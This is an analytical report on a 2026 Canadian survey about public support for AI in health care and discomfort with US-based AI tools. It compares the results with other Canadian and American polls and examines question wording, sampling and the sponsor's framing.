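# The 2026 survey of Canadians on AI in health care and tools based in the United States

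## What did the survey ask, and what did it find?

The two main findings of a national survey of 1,037 Canadians were that 75% supported using artificial intelligence (AI) to help health professionals reach a diagnosis, and 68% were uncomfortable with their health system using AI tools based in the United States. Nanos Research, a polling company, conducted the survey online from 30 August to 2 September 2026 and released it with Santis Health, a consulting firm, on 1 October.

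If everyone answered both questions, at least 43% of respondents must support AI in diagnosis and also be uneasy about American tools, since the shares holding each view (75% and 68%) add up to 143%. That is at least three in five of those uneasy about American tools. Richardson (2026), in *Canadians embrace AI in health care, but not U.S.-based tools, survey finds*, a report for CTV News, took the results to suggest that Canadians separate the technology from the companies and countries behind it, which fits at least that 43%.

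### Who runs health care in Canada

Each of Canada's ten provinces and three territories runs its own public insurance plan, which pays for hospital and doctors' care out of taxes. The provinces also write most of the law on patients' records. The federal government helps fund the plans, sets conditions on that funding, and licenses medical devices, including some of the software used to read scans. A patient who needs a specialist usually sees a family doctor or nurse practitioner first, gets a referral, and then waits for an appointment.

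One survey question asked about "the Canadian health system" using US-based tools, but no single buyer acts for that whole system. A provincial agency, a hospital or a family doctor's clinic may each choose its own software. The C.D. Howe Institute's *AI Scribes Demonstrate Healthcare AI’s Potential, but Fragmentation Risks Canada’s Commercialization Opportunity* presents the conclusions of a working group that discussed how having 13 jurisdictions makes it harder for companies to sell health technology. Some members doubted that changing how governments buy things could fix this, because the fragmentation comes from Canadian federalism itself.

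Jacques and Parkin (2026) reported in January, in *Canadians See Improvements in Their Health-Care Systems*, that the public remains divided on which government should lead health reform. The 86% of respondents in the Santis survey who want the federal government to do more about AI companies and health data may therefore include some who want regulation but have no strong view that it should come from Ottawa.

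### The results

The table combines the results in CTV's coverage with those Santis features on its website. CTV published Richardson's article in English, and its sister outlet Noovo ran a French translation, Richardson's *Les Canadiens favorables à l’utilisation de l’IA* (2026), which includes several more figures. Santis highlights three of the numbers on the overview page for its survey series, Santis Health's *Canadian Health Perspective* (2026), which also directs readers to the full results and detailed data.

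| Respondents' view | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Support AI assisting health professionals with diagnosis | 75% | Richardson |
| AI should diagnose patients on its own | 5% | Richardson |
| Open to AI reviewing medical tests or scans if it means seeing a specialist sooner | 71% | Richardson; Santis Health |
| Uncomfortable or somewhat uncomfortable with the health system using US-based AI tools | 68% | Richardson |
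| Want their health data to stay in Canada and not train AI models abroad | 80% | Richardson; Santis Health (location only) |
| The federal government should do more to regulate how AI companies use health data | 86% | Richardson (French); Santis Health |
| Already use AI-based health tools | two in five | Richardson (French) |
| Support government funding of AI for new drugs and devices and for running the health system | over 80% | Richardson (French) |
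| AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks | nearly twice as many as hold the opposite | Richardson (French) |

Both main findings, the 75% and the 68%, are given here as CTV reported them, and there is little reason to doubt them. A comparison of the sources shows only one error. The French article gives 61% for the question about seeing a specialist sooner, while Santis and the English article both give 71%. The obvious explanation is a translator's error, because the French words for the two numbers, *soixante-et-un* and *soixante-et-onze*, differ only in the last part.

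CTV's articles and Santis's overview page both paraphrase the questions, and several of the results could mean different things depending on the exact wording Nanos used.

In the Nanos survey, 75% of respondents support AI as an assistant in diagnosis, and only 5% would let it diagnose alone. These figures may come from two separate questions or from one question with a list of options, such as AI assisting, AI diagnosing alone, or no AI at all. If there was one question, the other 20% either want AI kept out of diagnosis or are unsure.

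Respondents were asked whether they would be open to AI reviewing their tests or scans *if it meant seeing a specialist sooner*, which is a large inducement in a country where people commonly wait for specialists. As reported, the question did not require them to weigh the shorter wait against a risk that the software would miss something. The 71% result is good evidence that people would trade some human review for speed, but weaker evidence that they like the idea of a machine reading their scans. It is not evidence that AI would shorten the wait, which the question assumes.

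More than eight in ten respondents support government funding of AI to develop medicines and medical devices and to manage the health system better, but the question as reported doesn't mention the cost. People support public spending more readily when they aren't shown what they would pay. In the May 2026 wave of the same series, only 43% were open or somewhat open to paying more personal tax earmarked for health care, according to Nanos Research's *Why Canadians want healthcare to change* (2026).

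Depending on what counts as an AI health tool, the two in five who already use one might include people who ask a chatbot about a rash and people whose watch flags an irregular heartbeat. At least half of these users also want their health data to stay in Canada and out of foreign AI training (40 plus 80 is 120, so at least 20% of the sample is in both groups). Liaison Strategies' *AI in Health Care* notes that the same person may worry about data sharing and still ask ChatGPT, an American product, for advice.

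The comparison of benefits and drawbacks is the least informative item on the list, because a ratio doesn't show how many people hold each view. Both 60% against 31% and 30% against 16% are nearly two to one, but in the second case more than half the country is undecided.

### How Nanos found its respondents

Richardson describes an online survey of 1,037 Canadians. Pollsters can recruit people for an online survey in two quite different ways. Many send their questions to a panel of people who have signed up to answer surveys, often for small rewards. Others call randomly chosen telephone numbers and let the people who agree to take part answer on the web. Whether a margin of error makes sense depends on which method was used.

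Nanos very probably reached the respondents by phone, as part of an omnibus, a survey in which several clients buy questions in a single interview. It ran an omnibus on the same dates, 30 August to 2 September 2026, in which CTV and the *Globe and Mail* newspaper bought questions on trade. Nanos Research's *Canadians back rejection of the recent US trade deal* (2026) explains that the company dialled random landline and mobile numbers across the country, called back up to five times, and interviewed people in what it calls a hybrid of telephone and online. That omnibus had 1,037 respondents, exactly as many as the Santis survey, which would be a remarkable coincidence if the two were separate. The May wave for Santis had also run in an omnibus, with the same method. Still, this is an inference from matching dates and numbers, and neither CTV's articles nor Santis's overview page confirms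 it.

If it is right, the sample is close to a probability sample, one in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection. For such a sample, statisticians can work out how far chance alone is likely to move a result. The usual formula for the margin of error, at the level of confidence that pollsters call 19 times out of 20, is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the share who gave an answer and n is the number of people who took part. With p = 0.68 and n = 1,037, the part under the root is 0.2176/1,037, or about 0.00021. Its square root is about 0.0145, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.028. So the margin for the 68% figure is about 2.8 percentage points either way, a range from roughly 65% to 71%. For the 5% who would let AI diagnose alone it is only 1.3 points, because results near zero or 100% vary less. Nanos gives a single margin of 3.1 points for the whole omnibus,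 which is close to what the formula yields in the worst case, a 50–50 split.

That calculation accounts only for chance in who was sampled. It leaves out the people who hang up on pollsters, who may differ from those who stay on the line. It also leaves out the effect of weighting. In the omnibus, 480 of the 1,037 respondents were 55 or older and 209 were under 35. Nanos counts some answers more than others so that the sample matches the census by age and gender, which makes the results somewhat less precise.

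The margin-of-error formula does not apply to an ordinary online panel, because members chose to join and nobody knows what chance a given Canadian had of being among them. Signing up more of the same kind of people does not fix this. Abacus Data's *National OMNI* (2025) gives a margin of 1.8 points for a panel survey of 3,000 people, but specifies that this is the margin for a "comparable" random sample. For an online poll of 1,159 Canadians, Ipsos (2026) reports a "credibility interval" of 3.5 points instead of a margin of error, which is wider than the 2.9 points the textbook formula would give. Panels are a particular concern for a survey about AI, because people who enjoy online questionnaires may well be more comfortable with software than their neighbours are. If Nanos did use a panel, its figure for how many Canadians use AI health tools would be the one to trust least.

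None of this weakens the main findings much, since both 75% and 68% would still be majorities after an error of ten points. Sampling error would matter more for comparisons between regions or age groups, which Nanos included in its report on the May wave. CTV's articles give no such comparisons for the AI questions. If the omnibus is the right survey, the regional groups were small, with 100 people in the Atlantic provinces, 151 in British Columbia, 217 in Quebec and 348 in Ontario. Discomfort with US-based tools would have to differ by about 12 points between British Columbia and the Atlantic provinces before chance became an unlikely explanation.

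The trade questions in the same interview may also have affected the answers about AI. The clients of that omnibus asked people whether they supported rejecting a trade deal with the United States, whether they had stopped buying American goods because of President Donald Trump's comments about Canada, and whether the US is a trustworthy ally. Nanos Research found that 77% had avoided American goods and services and that 74% disagreed or somewhat disagreed that the US is trustworthy. Someone who has just answered those questions is unlikely to be neutral about an AI tool "based in the United States". The trade questions could therefore have pushed the 68% up, but only if they came before the health questions. CTV's articles do not give the order, and pollsters often shuffle or separate topics to limit such effects.

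### What the percentages combine

The 68% combines people who said they were "uncomfortable" with those who said "somewhat uncomfortable", and CTV does not report how many gave each answer. That split can vary widely, as it did between two other questions from the same four days of interviewing. Nanos Research also found that 68% of Canadians were worried about how tariffs would affect them personally, made up of 23% who were "worried" and 45% who were "somewhat worried". When asked whether the US is a trustworthy ally, 53% disagreed and 21% somewhat disagreed. The discomfort with American AI tools might be a firm objection held by half the country, or a mild unease that most people would drop if their own doctor recommended the product.

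The other headline numbers may well be sums too, since Nanos often uses four-point scales and Santis tends to combine the two positive answers when it publishes. Santis reports on its web page that 91% of Canadians in the May wave called it important for the health system to change "now". In the underlying results, 64% chose "important" and 27% chose "somewhat important", and the full question, as Nanos Research printed it, does not contain the word "now". This embellishment is small, but it is a reason to be cautious about relying on the wording of the October headline figures.

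The 75% who support AI assisting with diagnosis may also include people who only somewhat support it. In May, when Nanos asked about health professionals using AI to help with diagnosis and treatment plans, 27% were open to it and 40% were somewhat open. If the autumn answers split in the same proportion, only about three in ten Canadians would choose "support" rather than "somewhat support". This is a rough estimate and not a survey finding, since the question and scale may have been different, but it suggests that the support could be as tentative as the discomfort.

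The 80% figure has a different problem, because the item, as Richardson reports it, combines two wishes, that people's health data stay in Canada and that nobody abroad train AI models on them. A patient who holds only one of these wishes has no accurate answer to choose. For example, someone might accept a hospital keeping records on a server in Ohio as long as no company trains a model on them, or might care a great deal about where the records are kept but not object to a foreign laboratory training a model on anonymous copies.

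How much combining two wishes in one item distorts the result depends on how people answered it. If everyone agreed only when they wanted both things, then at least 80% want the data kept in Canada and at least 80% oppose foreign training. If some agreed because one half appealed to them, the true share for each wish could be lower than 80%. Santis Health shortens the item to wanting health data "kept in Canada", which leaves out the training half, though that half may account for much of the agreement. The item, as reported, also doesn't cover training inside Canada, so a person among the 80% could be happy for a Toronto hospital to build a model from the same records.

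Santis's summary also leaves out part of the regulation finding. In the French article, 86% want Ottawa to do more to regulate how AI companies use health data. Santis writes that they want it "to do more to regulate AI companies", which is a much broader demand. The narrower version is safer to rely on because it is more specific and fits a survey about health care.

The phrase "based in the United States" could describe the company that makes a tool, the servers that hold the data, or both. An American firm can run its product from a data centre in Montreal, and a Canadian start-up can rent computers in Virginia. Respondents had to decide for themselves which of these they were objecting to, and presumably they did not all decide alike. The French article uses the phrase *provenant des États-Unis* (coming from the United States), which suggests the maker more than the servers. But the article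 is a translation of CTV's, so its wording may not match what Nanos asked French-speaking respondents.

CTV's articles do not report how the same people would feel about AI tools based in Canada or France, which would be the most helpful comparison. If 30% were also uncomfortable with Canadian tools, a good part of the 68% would reflect unease about AI in the health system generally, and less of it would be about the tools being American than the headline suggests. The 75% support for AI in diagnosis is evidence against very large general unease, but there could still be moderate unease, because a person can support AI in principle and still feel uncomfortable about any particular system handling their file.

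### The sponsor and its reading

Santis Health has an interest in the subject because it advises organisations in Canadian health care. Its survey page says it works with the sector's leaders to "navigate the opportunities and challenges of AI integration". When the federal government published a national AI strategy in June 2026, Santis responded with a paper, *AI for All* (2026), which drew on the May survey to argue that the strategy fell short for health care. Santis called the strategy a strong start but wrote that it "needs to go further and faster". The firm also said it would help its clients respond to any opportunities the strategy created, and invited readers to get in touch.

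A sponsor's influence is more likely to appear in the choice of questions and the description of the answers than in the numbers themselves. Nanos is an established pollster with a reputation to protect, and several of the results, especially the 68%, are awkward for anyone who hopes hospitals will buy AI quickly. A question that offers a faster appointment in return for accepting AI is the kind a firm in this business would ask. CTV's articles mention no question about what people would want to happen after an AI error.

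Santis's interest is easiest to see in how it described the results. Patrick Nelson, the firm's managing partner, told CTV that the survey "shows a clear public mandate to change the system and drive innovation". In June, Nelson had written, based on the May wave, that nine in ten Canadians calling for change was "not a nudge — it's a mandate", as CP24 (2026), a Toronto news channel, reported. The press release for that wave, Santis Health's *Nine in Ten Canadians Call for Widespread Health System Change* (2026), also used the phrase "a clear mandate for evolution and change", and Santis titled the wave itself *The Innovation Mandate*. By October, the firm had been talking of a mandate for four months, and it fitted the new results to a conclusion it already held.

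"Mandate" is a strong word for answers to a pollster. Voters who give a government a mandate have usually heard the case against it and have some idea of the cost. The survey's respondents gave their first reactions to short questions, most of which didn't mention a cost.

In a statement about the same results, which Noovo published in French, Nik Nanos, the chief data scientist of Nanos Research, said that Canadians' optimism about what AI can bring depends on whether policymakers can guarantee clearer accountability and better privacy protection. Nelson told CTV that Canadians want the government "to step up to regulate and fund" AI, but presented regulation as something they want alongside innovation rather than as a condition of their optimism. Santis's web page is closer to Nanos's interpretation than to that of Nelson, its managing partner, since it introduces the October survey as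 being about how Canadians see AI fitting into their care and "the conditions they attach to their support".

The results in CTV's articles prove neither version. To show that support depends on safeguards, Nanos would have had to ask people whether they would still back AI in diagnosis without them, and CTV reports no such question. The conditional reading is still the better guess. More respondents wanted tighter federal rules on health data (86%) than supported either of the clinical uses of AI that CTV reported. At least 61% of the sample both supported AI in diagnosis and wanted tighter rules, even if everyone who opposed AI in diagnosis also wanted those rules.

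## Do other surveys find the same support for AI in care?

Most other surveys find less support than the September survey, in which 75% backed AI-assisted diagnosis. Pollsters who asked Canadians about AI in health care between November 2025 and May 2026 found support ranging from under a quarter to 67%. Much of that spread comes from whether people who are only mildly in favour are counted as supporters. They seem to make up about four in ten Canadians, so including them produces a majority, while leaving them out reduces support to a third or less.

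The 67% comes from the survey that Nanos Research conducted for Santis in May 2026. Liaison Strategies polled people by automated phone call at almost the same time and got much lower numbers. The largest survey is an annual one that Canada Health Infoway (2026), a federally funded digital health agency, runs with the polling firm Léger. The pollster Environics Research published the lowest figures, in *Do Canadians Trust AI in Healthcare? It Depends* (2025). Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Using AI for self-care often leads to harm* (2026) describes a survey that Abacus Data conducted for the Canadian Medical Association (CMA), which represents doctors.

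| Survey | Dates | Sample and method | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanos Research for Santis | 3–6 May 2026 | 1,003 people, recruited by calls to random numbers | Open to trying, "in order to improve access to healthcare": providers using AI "to assist with diagnosis and treatment plans and help keep up with changing information" | 27% open, 40% somewhat open |
| Liaison Strategies | 4–16 May 2026 | 1,526 people, automated calls to random numbers | Comfortable with AI scanning X-rays or skin for cancer before a doctor (paraphrase) | 42% |
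| | | | Comfortable with an AI note-taker during a visit (paraphrase) | 31% |
| | | | Comfortable with AI diagnosing and prescribing with no doctor involved (paraphrase) | 13% |
| Canada Health Infoway, 2025 survey | From 27 February 2026 | 11,311 people, online panel | "I am comfortable with AI being used in my health care" | 35% |
| Canada Health Infoway, 2024 survey | February 2025 | 12,153 people, online panel | "I am comfortable with AI being used in health care" | 27% |
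| Environics Research | Published 20 November 2025 | Not stated | Where people are comfortable with AI helping to make decisions, across several sectors (paraphrase) | For health professionals, from 10.5% of people in poor health to 20.9% of those in very good health |
| CMA and Abacus Data | 3–13 November 2025 | 5,000 people, online | Trust AI to provide accurate health information (paraphrase) | 27% |

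### People who are mildly in favour

Nanos Research offered four answers, from "open" to "not open", and only 4% of people said they were unsure. AI drew more "somewhat open" answers than any of the other eight ideas for improving access that Nanos tested in the same question. In contrast, 69% were fully open to getting routine care from nurse practitioners, pharmacists and other professionals who aren't doctors. Six of the nine ideas had majority support, and AI was the only one of those six for which more people answered "somewhat open" than "open".

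The 2023 round of Infoway's survey shows a similar pattern. It asked "How comfortable are you with AI being used as a tool in health care?" and allowed four answers, from very uncomfortable to very comfortable. *Listening to Patients’ Voices on the Use of AI in Health Care* (Chandrasekaran, Takale and Moustakas, 2025) reports that, of the 6,904 people who completed all the AI questions, 44.6% were moderately comfortable and 42.4% were uncomfortable to some degree. The other 13% must have been very comfortable, the only remaining answer, which brings the total who were comfortable to nearly 58%. The paper's abstract gives that total as 44.6%, which leaves out the very comfortable group.

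Environics seems to have shown people a list of settings, such as banks, workplaces and health care, and asked where they were comfortable with AI. It reports a share who were comfortable nowhere, as a list of this kind would produce. Anyone who is undecided or reads quickly leaves the health care box empty and counts as not comfortable. Many of the people who told Nanos they were "somewhat open" would probably have left it empty too. Without the "somewhat open" answers, Nanos's 67% falls to 27%, which is not far above the figure of about 21% in Environics's more comfortable groups.

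The CMA's 27% measures trust in AI to give people accurate health information with no clinician involved, so it doesn't belong in the comparison. Someone can distrust a chatbot and still be happy for a radiologist to use software. In the same survey, 85% trusted physicians to help them navigate health information, so a doctor's involvement could greatly change how people feel about AI. Distrust doesn't stop people from using chatbots either, since Canadian Healthcare Technology reports that about half use AI tools to diagnose or treat their own health problems.

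### The change in Infoway's question

Canada Health Infoway has asked about AI for longer than the other Canadian pollsters in the table, and its results appear to show a sharp drop in comfort followed by a partial recovery. In its *2021 Canadian Digital Health Survey*, 60% of Canadians were comfortable with AI in health care. The figure was about 58% in 2023, 27% in the 2024 survey and 35% in the 2025 survey.

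Canada Health Infoway changed its question between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, so comfort probably did not halve in little more than a year. The 2023 survey used a scale from very uncomfortable to very comfortable. The *2024 Canadian Digital Health Survey* asked how far people agreed with the statement "I am comfortable with AI being used in health care". Questions of this kind usually include a neutral option. If Infoway offered one, many people who would have called themselves moderately comfortable in 2023 could have chosen it.

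Another possible explanation is that Chandrasekaran and colleagues left out 3,226 people whose answers on AI were incomplete, and people who skip questions about AI may well be warier of it. But even if none of them had been comfortable, the 3,977 comfortable people in the analysis would still be 39% of all 10,130 who took the survey, before weighting. That is well above 27%, so missing answers can't explain the whole drop. The new wording is the most likely cause of most of it, though there could also have been a smaller real decline.

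The rise from 27% to 35% is better evidence of a change in opinion, because the two questions were nearly the same. Canada Health Infoway's *2025 Canadian Digital Health Survey* only changed "health care" to "my health care". The extra word is more likely to have lowered agreement than raised it, because people are often more careful about their own treatment than about the health system. But a change earlier in the list may have raised agreement by making AI seem more ordinary. The first statement about AI in the 2025 survey mentioned that Canadian health care already uses it, with triage, transcription and radiology among the examples.

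Canada Health Infoway's 2024 and 2025 surveys each opened the year after the one in their name. *Understanding Canadian’s experiences with AI in healthcare and digital health* dates the opening of the 2025 survey to 27 February 2026, and *Understanding Canadians' experiences with digital health* dates that of the 2024 survey to February 2025, so the eight-point rise took about a year. Both surveys used online panels, for which Infoway rightly declines to give a margin of error, but a bias that stays the same from year to year has little effect on a comparison over time.

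Infoway's 35% is still hard to compare with the 75% in the September survey. "AI being used in my health care" could mean anything from appointment booking to robotic surgery, and people's answers will depend on which they imagine. In the 2025 survey, Infoway added a statement about AI assisting "my health provider with making clinical decisions", which is much closer to what Nanos asked, but Infoway's press release gives only the figure for the general statement.

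### Two results on medical scans

The September survey and Liaison's both included a question about AI looking at scans, and the results were 29 points apart.

| | September survey | Liaison |
|---|---|---|
| Task | AI reviewing medical tests or scans | AI scanning X-rays or skin for cancer before a doctor |
| Benefit mentioned | Seeing a specialist sooner | None |
| Answer counted | Open | Comfortable |
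| Method | Online, with people very probably recruited by phone | Automated phone call |
| Result | 71% | 42% |

Sampling error could explain about four points of the gap between surveys of these sizes. The rest must come from the differences shown in the table or from a change in opinion over the summer, but opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in under four months.

The September question, as Richardson reports it, offered a faster appointment, which is an obvious reason for the higher figure. Liaison's question, as the firm describes it, offered no benefit. It also mentioned cancer, which makes a mistake easier to imagine, and described the AI looking before the doctor did.

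"Open" is also a lower bar than "comfortable". Being open to an AI tool means being willing to have it used, and plenty of people will accept a tool that bothers them somewhat.

The survey method probably matters less. Liaison's respondents pressed keys in answer to a recorded voice, and people who stay on the line for a recording may differ from those who agree to take a longer survey. But a group unusually wary of technology should also have used AI less, and Liaison's respondents didn't. Liaison found that 46% had asked a chatbot for medical advice in the past year. In the CMA's online survey, about half said they used AI to diagnose or treat themselves, and in the September survey, two in five said they used AI health tools. These questions aren't identical, but the answers are fairly close across the three methods. The results diverge when pollsters ask how people feel, which suggests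 that the wording explains the difference.

### What Americans told Pew

The best evidence on "open" and "comfortable" comes from the United States, because the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, used both words in questions to the same people. It surveyed 3,488 American adults from 22 to 28 June 2026. They belong to a panel, but Pew selects its members at random (Pasquini, 2026, *Methodology*), so the survey avoids the main weakness of panels that people sign up for.

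*Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that 60% of Americans were uncomfortable with AI in their own care for things like diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. Yet more than half were open to AI analysing scans and lab tests under a professional's supervision (CBS News, *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims*, 2026), so some of the 60% must have been open to AI reading their scans. The tasks differ somewhat, since treatment goes further than reading a scan, but Pew found this majority without promising a shorter wait. A good part of the 29-point gap between the two Canadian results would therefore probably have remained if the September survey had left out the faster appointment.

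The 60% may also depend on the question's wording. *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026), an article on the local news site Fingerlakes1.com, describes it as the share who would be uncomfortable if their provider "relied on" AI. That sounds as if the doctor defers to the software, rather than making the decision with its help. Some of those who objected might have answered differently if asked about AI assisting their doctor.

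The closest Canadian counterpart to Pew's question is Infoway's, which also asked about comfort and about people's own care. Infoway's result was 35%, compared with Pew's 30%. The two surveys used different methods and answer options, so the five-point gap is weak evidence of a national difference. The 75% from the September survey is less comparable with Pew's figure and doesn't show that Canadians are far keener on medical AI than Americans are.

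Americans were also almost evenly divided on whether AI would improve or worsen patients' health. In Pew's survey, 37% expected better health, 36% expected worse and 26% expected little difference.

### Why May to September is not a trend

Santis presents its May and September surveys as one series, and anyone who puts the results side by side will see support for AI in diagnosis rising from 67% to 75% in four months. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation. For two random samples, the margin of error on the difference is

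1.96 × √(0.67 × 0.33/1,003 + 0.75 × 0.25/1,037) ≈ 0.039,

or about four points, and the gap is eight.

That calculation shows only that the two questions would have got different answers from the whole population. It can't show that anyone changed their mind, because the questions were different. In May, people judged AI in diagnosis, in treatment plans and in keeping up with new information, all in a single question. The September question, as reported, covered only diagnosis. Someone who would let AI help find a tumour but not help choose the chemotherapy could say no in May and yes in September without changing their opinion.

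The May question also asked whether people were open to *trying* AI to improve access, while the September question asked whether they supported it. In May, the AI item appeared in random order among proposals such as higher taxes and private payment for surgery, while in September people answered a set of questions about AI. Any of these differences could shift a result by several points in either direction.

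Santis Health writes that the series tracks Canadians' attitudes, but that each survey covers a different part of their experience with the health system, so the second wave did not repeat the first. Nanos could measure a trend by asking the May question again with the same wording. Until then, the rise Infoway found, which started from a much lower level, is the better evidence that Canadians are getting more comfortable with AI in care.

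### Who is more comfortable

Chandrasekaran and colleagues estimated how comfort varied between groups in the 2023 survey, holding other characteristics constant. They report odds ratios, which compare the odds of something in two groups. The odds are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it isn't. Men's odds of giving a more comfortable answer were 1.5 times women's. If half of women were comfortable (odds of 1 to 1), about 60% of otherwise similar men would be (1.5 to 1).

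People with household incomes above $100,000 were more comfortable than those earning $60,000 to $100,000 (an odds ratio of 1.21), and people earning below $60,000 were less comfortable (0.87). People with graduate education and those who were good at finding health information online were also more comfortable. White respondents were less comfortable than those of Asian origin (0.77). People who were not Canadian citizens were more comfortable (1.49), but the analysis included only 323 of them.

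Pew's results for Americans are similar. Yam and colleagues found that 55% of upper-income adults expected AI to improve patients' health, compared with 25% of lower-income adults. Asian Americans were more open than other groups to several uses of AI. The income gap could matter if hospitals treat a national majority as consent, because poorer patients are less likely to belong to that majority.

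Younger people use medical AI more than older people but seem to like it less. Liaison found that 65% of Canadians aged 18 to 34 had used AI for medical advice, compared with 26% of those 65 and over. But in the 2023 Infoway data, the odds of being more comfortable with AI in health care were about one and a half times as high for people 65 and over as for the youngest group. In the United States, 45% of adults under 30 now expect AI to make patients' health worse, up from 29% in 2022. Among Americans 65 and over, 42% expect an improvement, up eight points since 2022.

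The May survey for Santis found a similar pattern, with 61% of people under 35 open or somewhat open to AI helping their providers, compared with 69% of those 55 and over. Only 159 people were in the younger group, and Nanos found no statistically significant differences by age, region or gender, so on its own the eight-point gap could easily be chance. Together with the Infoway and Pew results, however, the gap makes it unlikely that opposition to AI in clinics will disappear simply because younger patients replace older ones.

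In the 2023 data, each additional chronic condition went with slightly more comfort. Environics' results seem to conflict with this, since comfort with providers using AI was 10.5% among people who rated their health as poor and 20.9% among those who rated it very good. The results may differ because Chandrasekaran and colleagues adjusted for income, education and age, whereas Environics reported raw percentages, and people in poor health tend to have lower incomes. The effect of chronic conditions is also tiny, with an odds ratio of 1.04.

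Environics also found less comfort among people who think the health system is in crisis (14.3%) than among those who rate it excellent (20.3%). In the first group, 56% were not comfortable with AI in any of the settings, compared with 28% in the second. These results count against Santis's argument that frustration with health care amounts to a mandate for innovation. If the system was going to use AI, people who saw a crisis wanted it to cut waiting times. Their frustration seems to give them a clear idea of what AI should be for, but it doesn't seem to make them more comfortable with it.

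### Consent and disclosure

Nik Nanos interpreted the September results as showing that support depends on safeguards, and older surveys by Canada Health Infoway come closer to testing that idea. Infoway asked people how comfortable they were with scientists using their health data for AI research. In 2023, 64.7% were comfortable if they had given informed consent, and 47.4% were comfortable without consent if identifying details were removed. In 2021, the figures were 69% and 48%.

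Comfort was about 17 points higher with consent when the two questions about research data are compared, which is the fair comparison. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe comfort with AI as rising to 64.7% when consent is given, but they are comparing a question about research data with one about AI as a tool in health care. Liaison's result is consistent with the effect of consent, since only 39% supported sharing anonymous health records with researchers to improve AI tools.

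Kikuchi (2026) reports in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* that 72% of Americans consider it extremely or very important for their provider to tell them when AI is being used. This also fits Nanos's interpretation.

### Assistance and autonomy

Liaison's respondents were less comfortable with AI that listens to a visit and drafts the clinician's notes (31%) than with AI that checks X-rays or skin for cancer (42%), though a bad note would seem less dangerous than a missed tumour. This is probably because the note-taking software has to record a private conversation. Canada Health Infoway got a similar result in its 2024 survey, in which 38% said they would choose AI voice recognition for future visits (*Canadians Embrace Digital Health and Demand Greater Access to Health Information*, 2025). Experience with the software may make patients more comfortable with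 it, since 67% of those whose providers had used it felt that the provider spent more time focusing on them.

Support falls much further when no human is involved. In the September survey, 75% backed AI as an assistant in diagnosis and 5% would let it diagnose alone. In Liaison's poll, support was 42% for AI checking images before a doctor does and 13% for AI diagnosing and prescribing without a doctor. Within each poll, the same people answered both questions, so differences in sampling between the polls can't explain these drops.

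Pew found the same preference even for routine work. Translating for patients was the most widely accepted of the eight tasks it asked about. 78% of Americans were open to AI doing it, but 52% wanted a human to do a final review and only 26% would let AI do it alone. For insurance claims, 5% would let AI make decisions alone and 46% wanted it to have no part in them. Americans were similarly reluctant to let AI diagnose patients on its own.

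Faster care does not seem to make people much more willing to accept AI working alone. Liaison asked respondents to choose between an immediate diagnosis from AI and a two-week wait for a human doctor. Although 47% rated their access to a family doctor or clinic as poor, 68% chose to wait.

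## Why do Canadians object to tools based in the United States?

Canada's quarrel with the United States is probably the largest single reason for the 68%, but people may also fear for their privacy under foreign law, distrust technology companies wherever they are, or feel uneasy about AI in general. These motives are hard to tell apart. Most of the biggest AI companies are American, so someone who distrusts big technology companies would give Nanos the same answer as someone who is angry about tariffs.

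### The quarrel with the United States

President Trump announced tariffs on Canadian goods in February 2025 and more in March and April, while talking about making Canada the 51st American state. The US Supreme Court ruled the February tariffs invalid a year later, but the dispute continued into the talks on the North American trade agreement in July 2026. On 21 August, Prime Minister Mark Carney suspended those talks and recalled Canada's negotiators as the United States prepared to put 50% tariffs on roughly $28 billion of Canadian goods. He promised to match the tariffs dollar for dollar. Nanos began interviewing for the health survey nine days after Carney suspended the talks.

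Canadians already distrusted the United States by then. In February, 64% were concerned about it as a potential threat to Canada's sovereignty and 19% were not, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Majority concerned about possible threat from U.S. to Canada’s sovereignty* (2026). In another Nanos poll, described in Bloomberg's *US Poses Greater Security Threat Than China, Canada Says in Poll* (2026), 55% named the United States as the greatest risk to Canada's security, while 15% named China and 14% named Russia. Nanos conducted that poll just after Trump threatened Greenland, which may have raised the figure for the United States.

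The collapse of the talks probably added little to the 68%. Innovative Research Group's *Canada This Month* (2026) reports results from 24 and 25 August, between the suspension and the health survey. It found that 63% of respondents felt angry most or every time they thought about Trump's treatment of Canada, up from 58% in January but below the 67% of March 2025. Another question found that 53% felt betrayed, almost the same as in January. Approval of Ottawa's response to Trump rose from 41% earlier in August to 52%, so people had heard the news, but it seems to have changed their view of their own government more than their feelings about the American one.

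The poll that comes closest to a hospital's choice of software was taken just before the talks collapsed. Leger's *Canada* (2026) reports that 70% of 1,622 people thought it a good idea to restrict American-owned companies from bidding on federal or provincial government contracts, including 42% who thought it a very good idea. The question mentioned neither AI nor patients' records, so the quarrel alone can produce a majority about as large as the one in the health survey. Majorities of both Conservative voters (65%) and Liberal voters (80%) liked the idea.

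But Leger presented the restriction as a way to put pressure on Washington, and people can favour a boycott as a bargaining tactic while thinking the product is good. Support was also lower for measures that people would obviously pay for themselves. Only 48% supported a tax on American streaming services such as Netflix, and 46% supported a tariff on American fruit and vegetables. The health survey's question, as Richardson reports it, didn't mention what Canadians would give up by avoiding American tools. Some of the discomfort might fade if the alternative were a worse tool or a longer wait.

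The distrust extends to health information. Muskoka411's *Doctors Warn* reports that 77% of Canadians in the Canadian Medical Association's survey were concerned about an increase in false health information from the United States. Someone with that worry might well suspect that an American diagnostic tool would repeat it, an objection separate from tariffs and from who can see the data. However, 69% said that false information had made them sceptical of any health information online, so some of the 77% may distrust the internet more than they distrust the United States.

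### Privacy and foreign law

US law lets American authorities order some companies to hand over data stored in Canada, so patients have reason to worry about this. Polls show that Canadians care where their data are kept, but provide much less evidence about why.

CIRA (2026), the non-profit that manages Canada's .ca web addresses, found that 67% of respondents consider it important for their personal data to be on servers in Canada. The health survey's figure is higher, at 80%, but it also covers not wanting anyone abroad to train AI on the data, so the difference is only weak evidence that people are more protective of medical records.

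Neither question, as reported, mentioned foreign law. A person could want Canadian servers to keep data from American officials, to create jobs in Canada, or because they feel they should buy Canadian this year. CIRA found that the last two motives were common in online shopping. It reported that 65% preferred Canadian retailers when they had a choice, and 52% said their main reason was supporting the Canadian economy, buying Canadian or helping local businesses.

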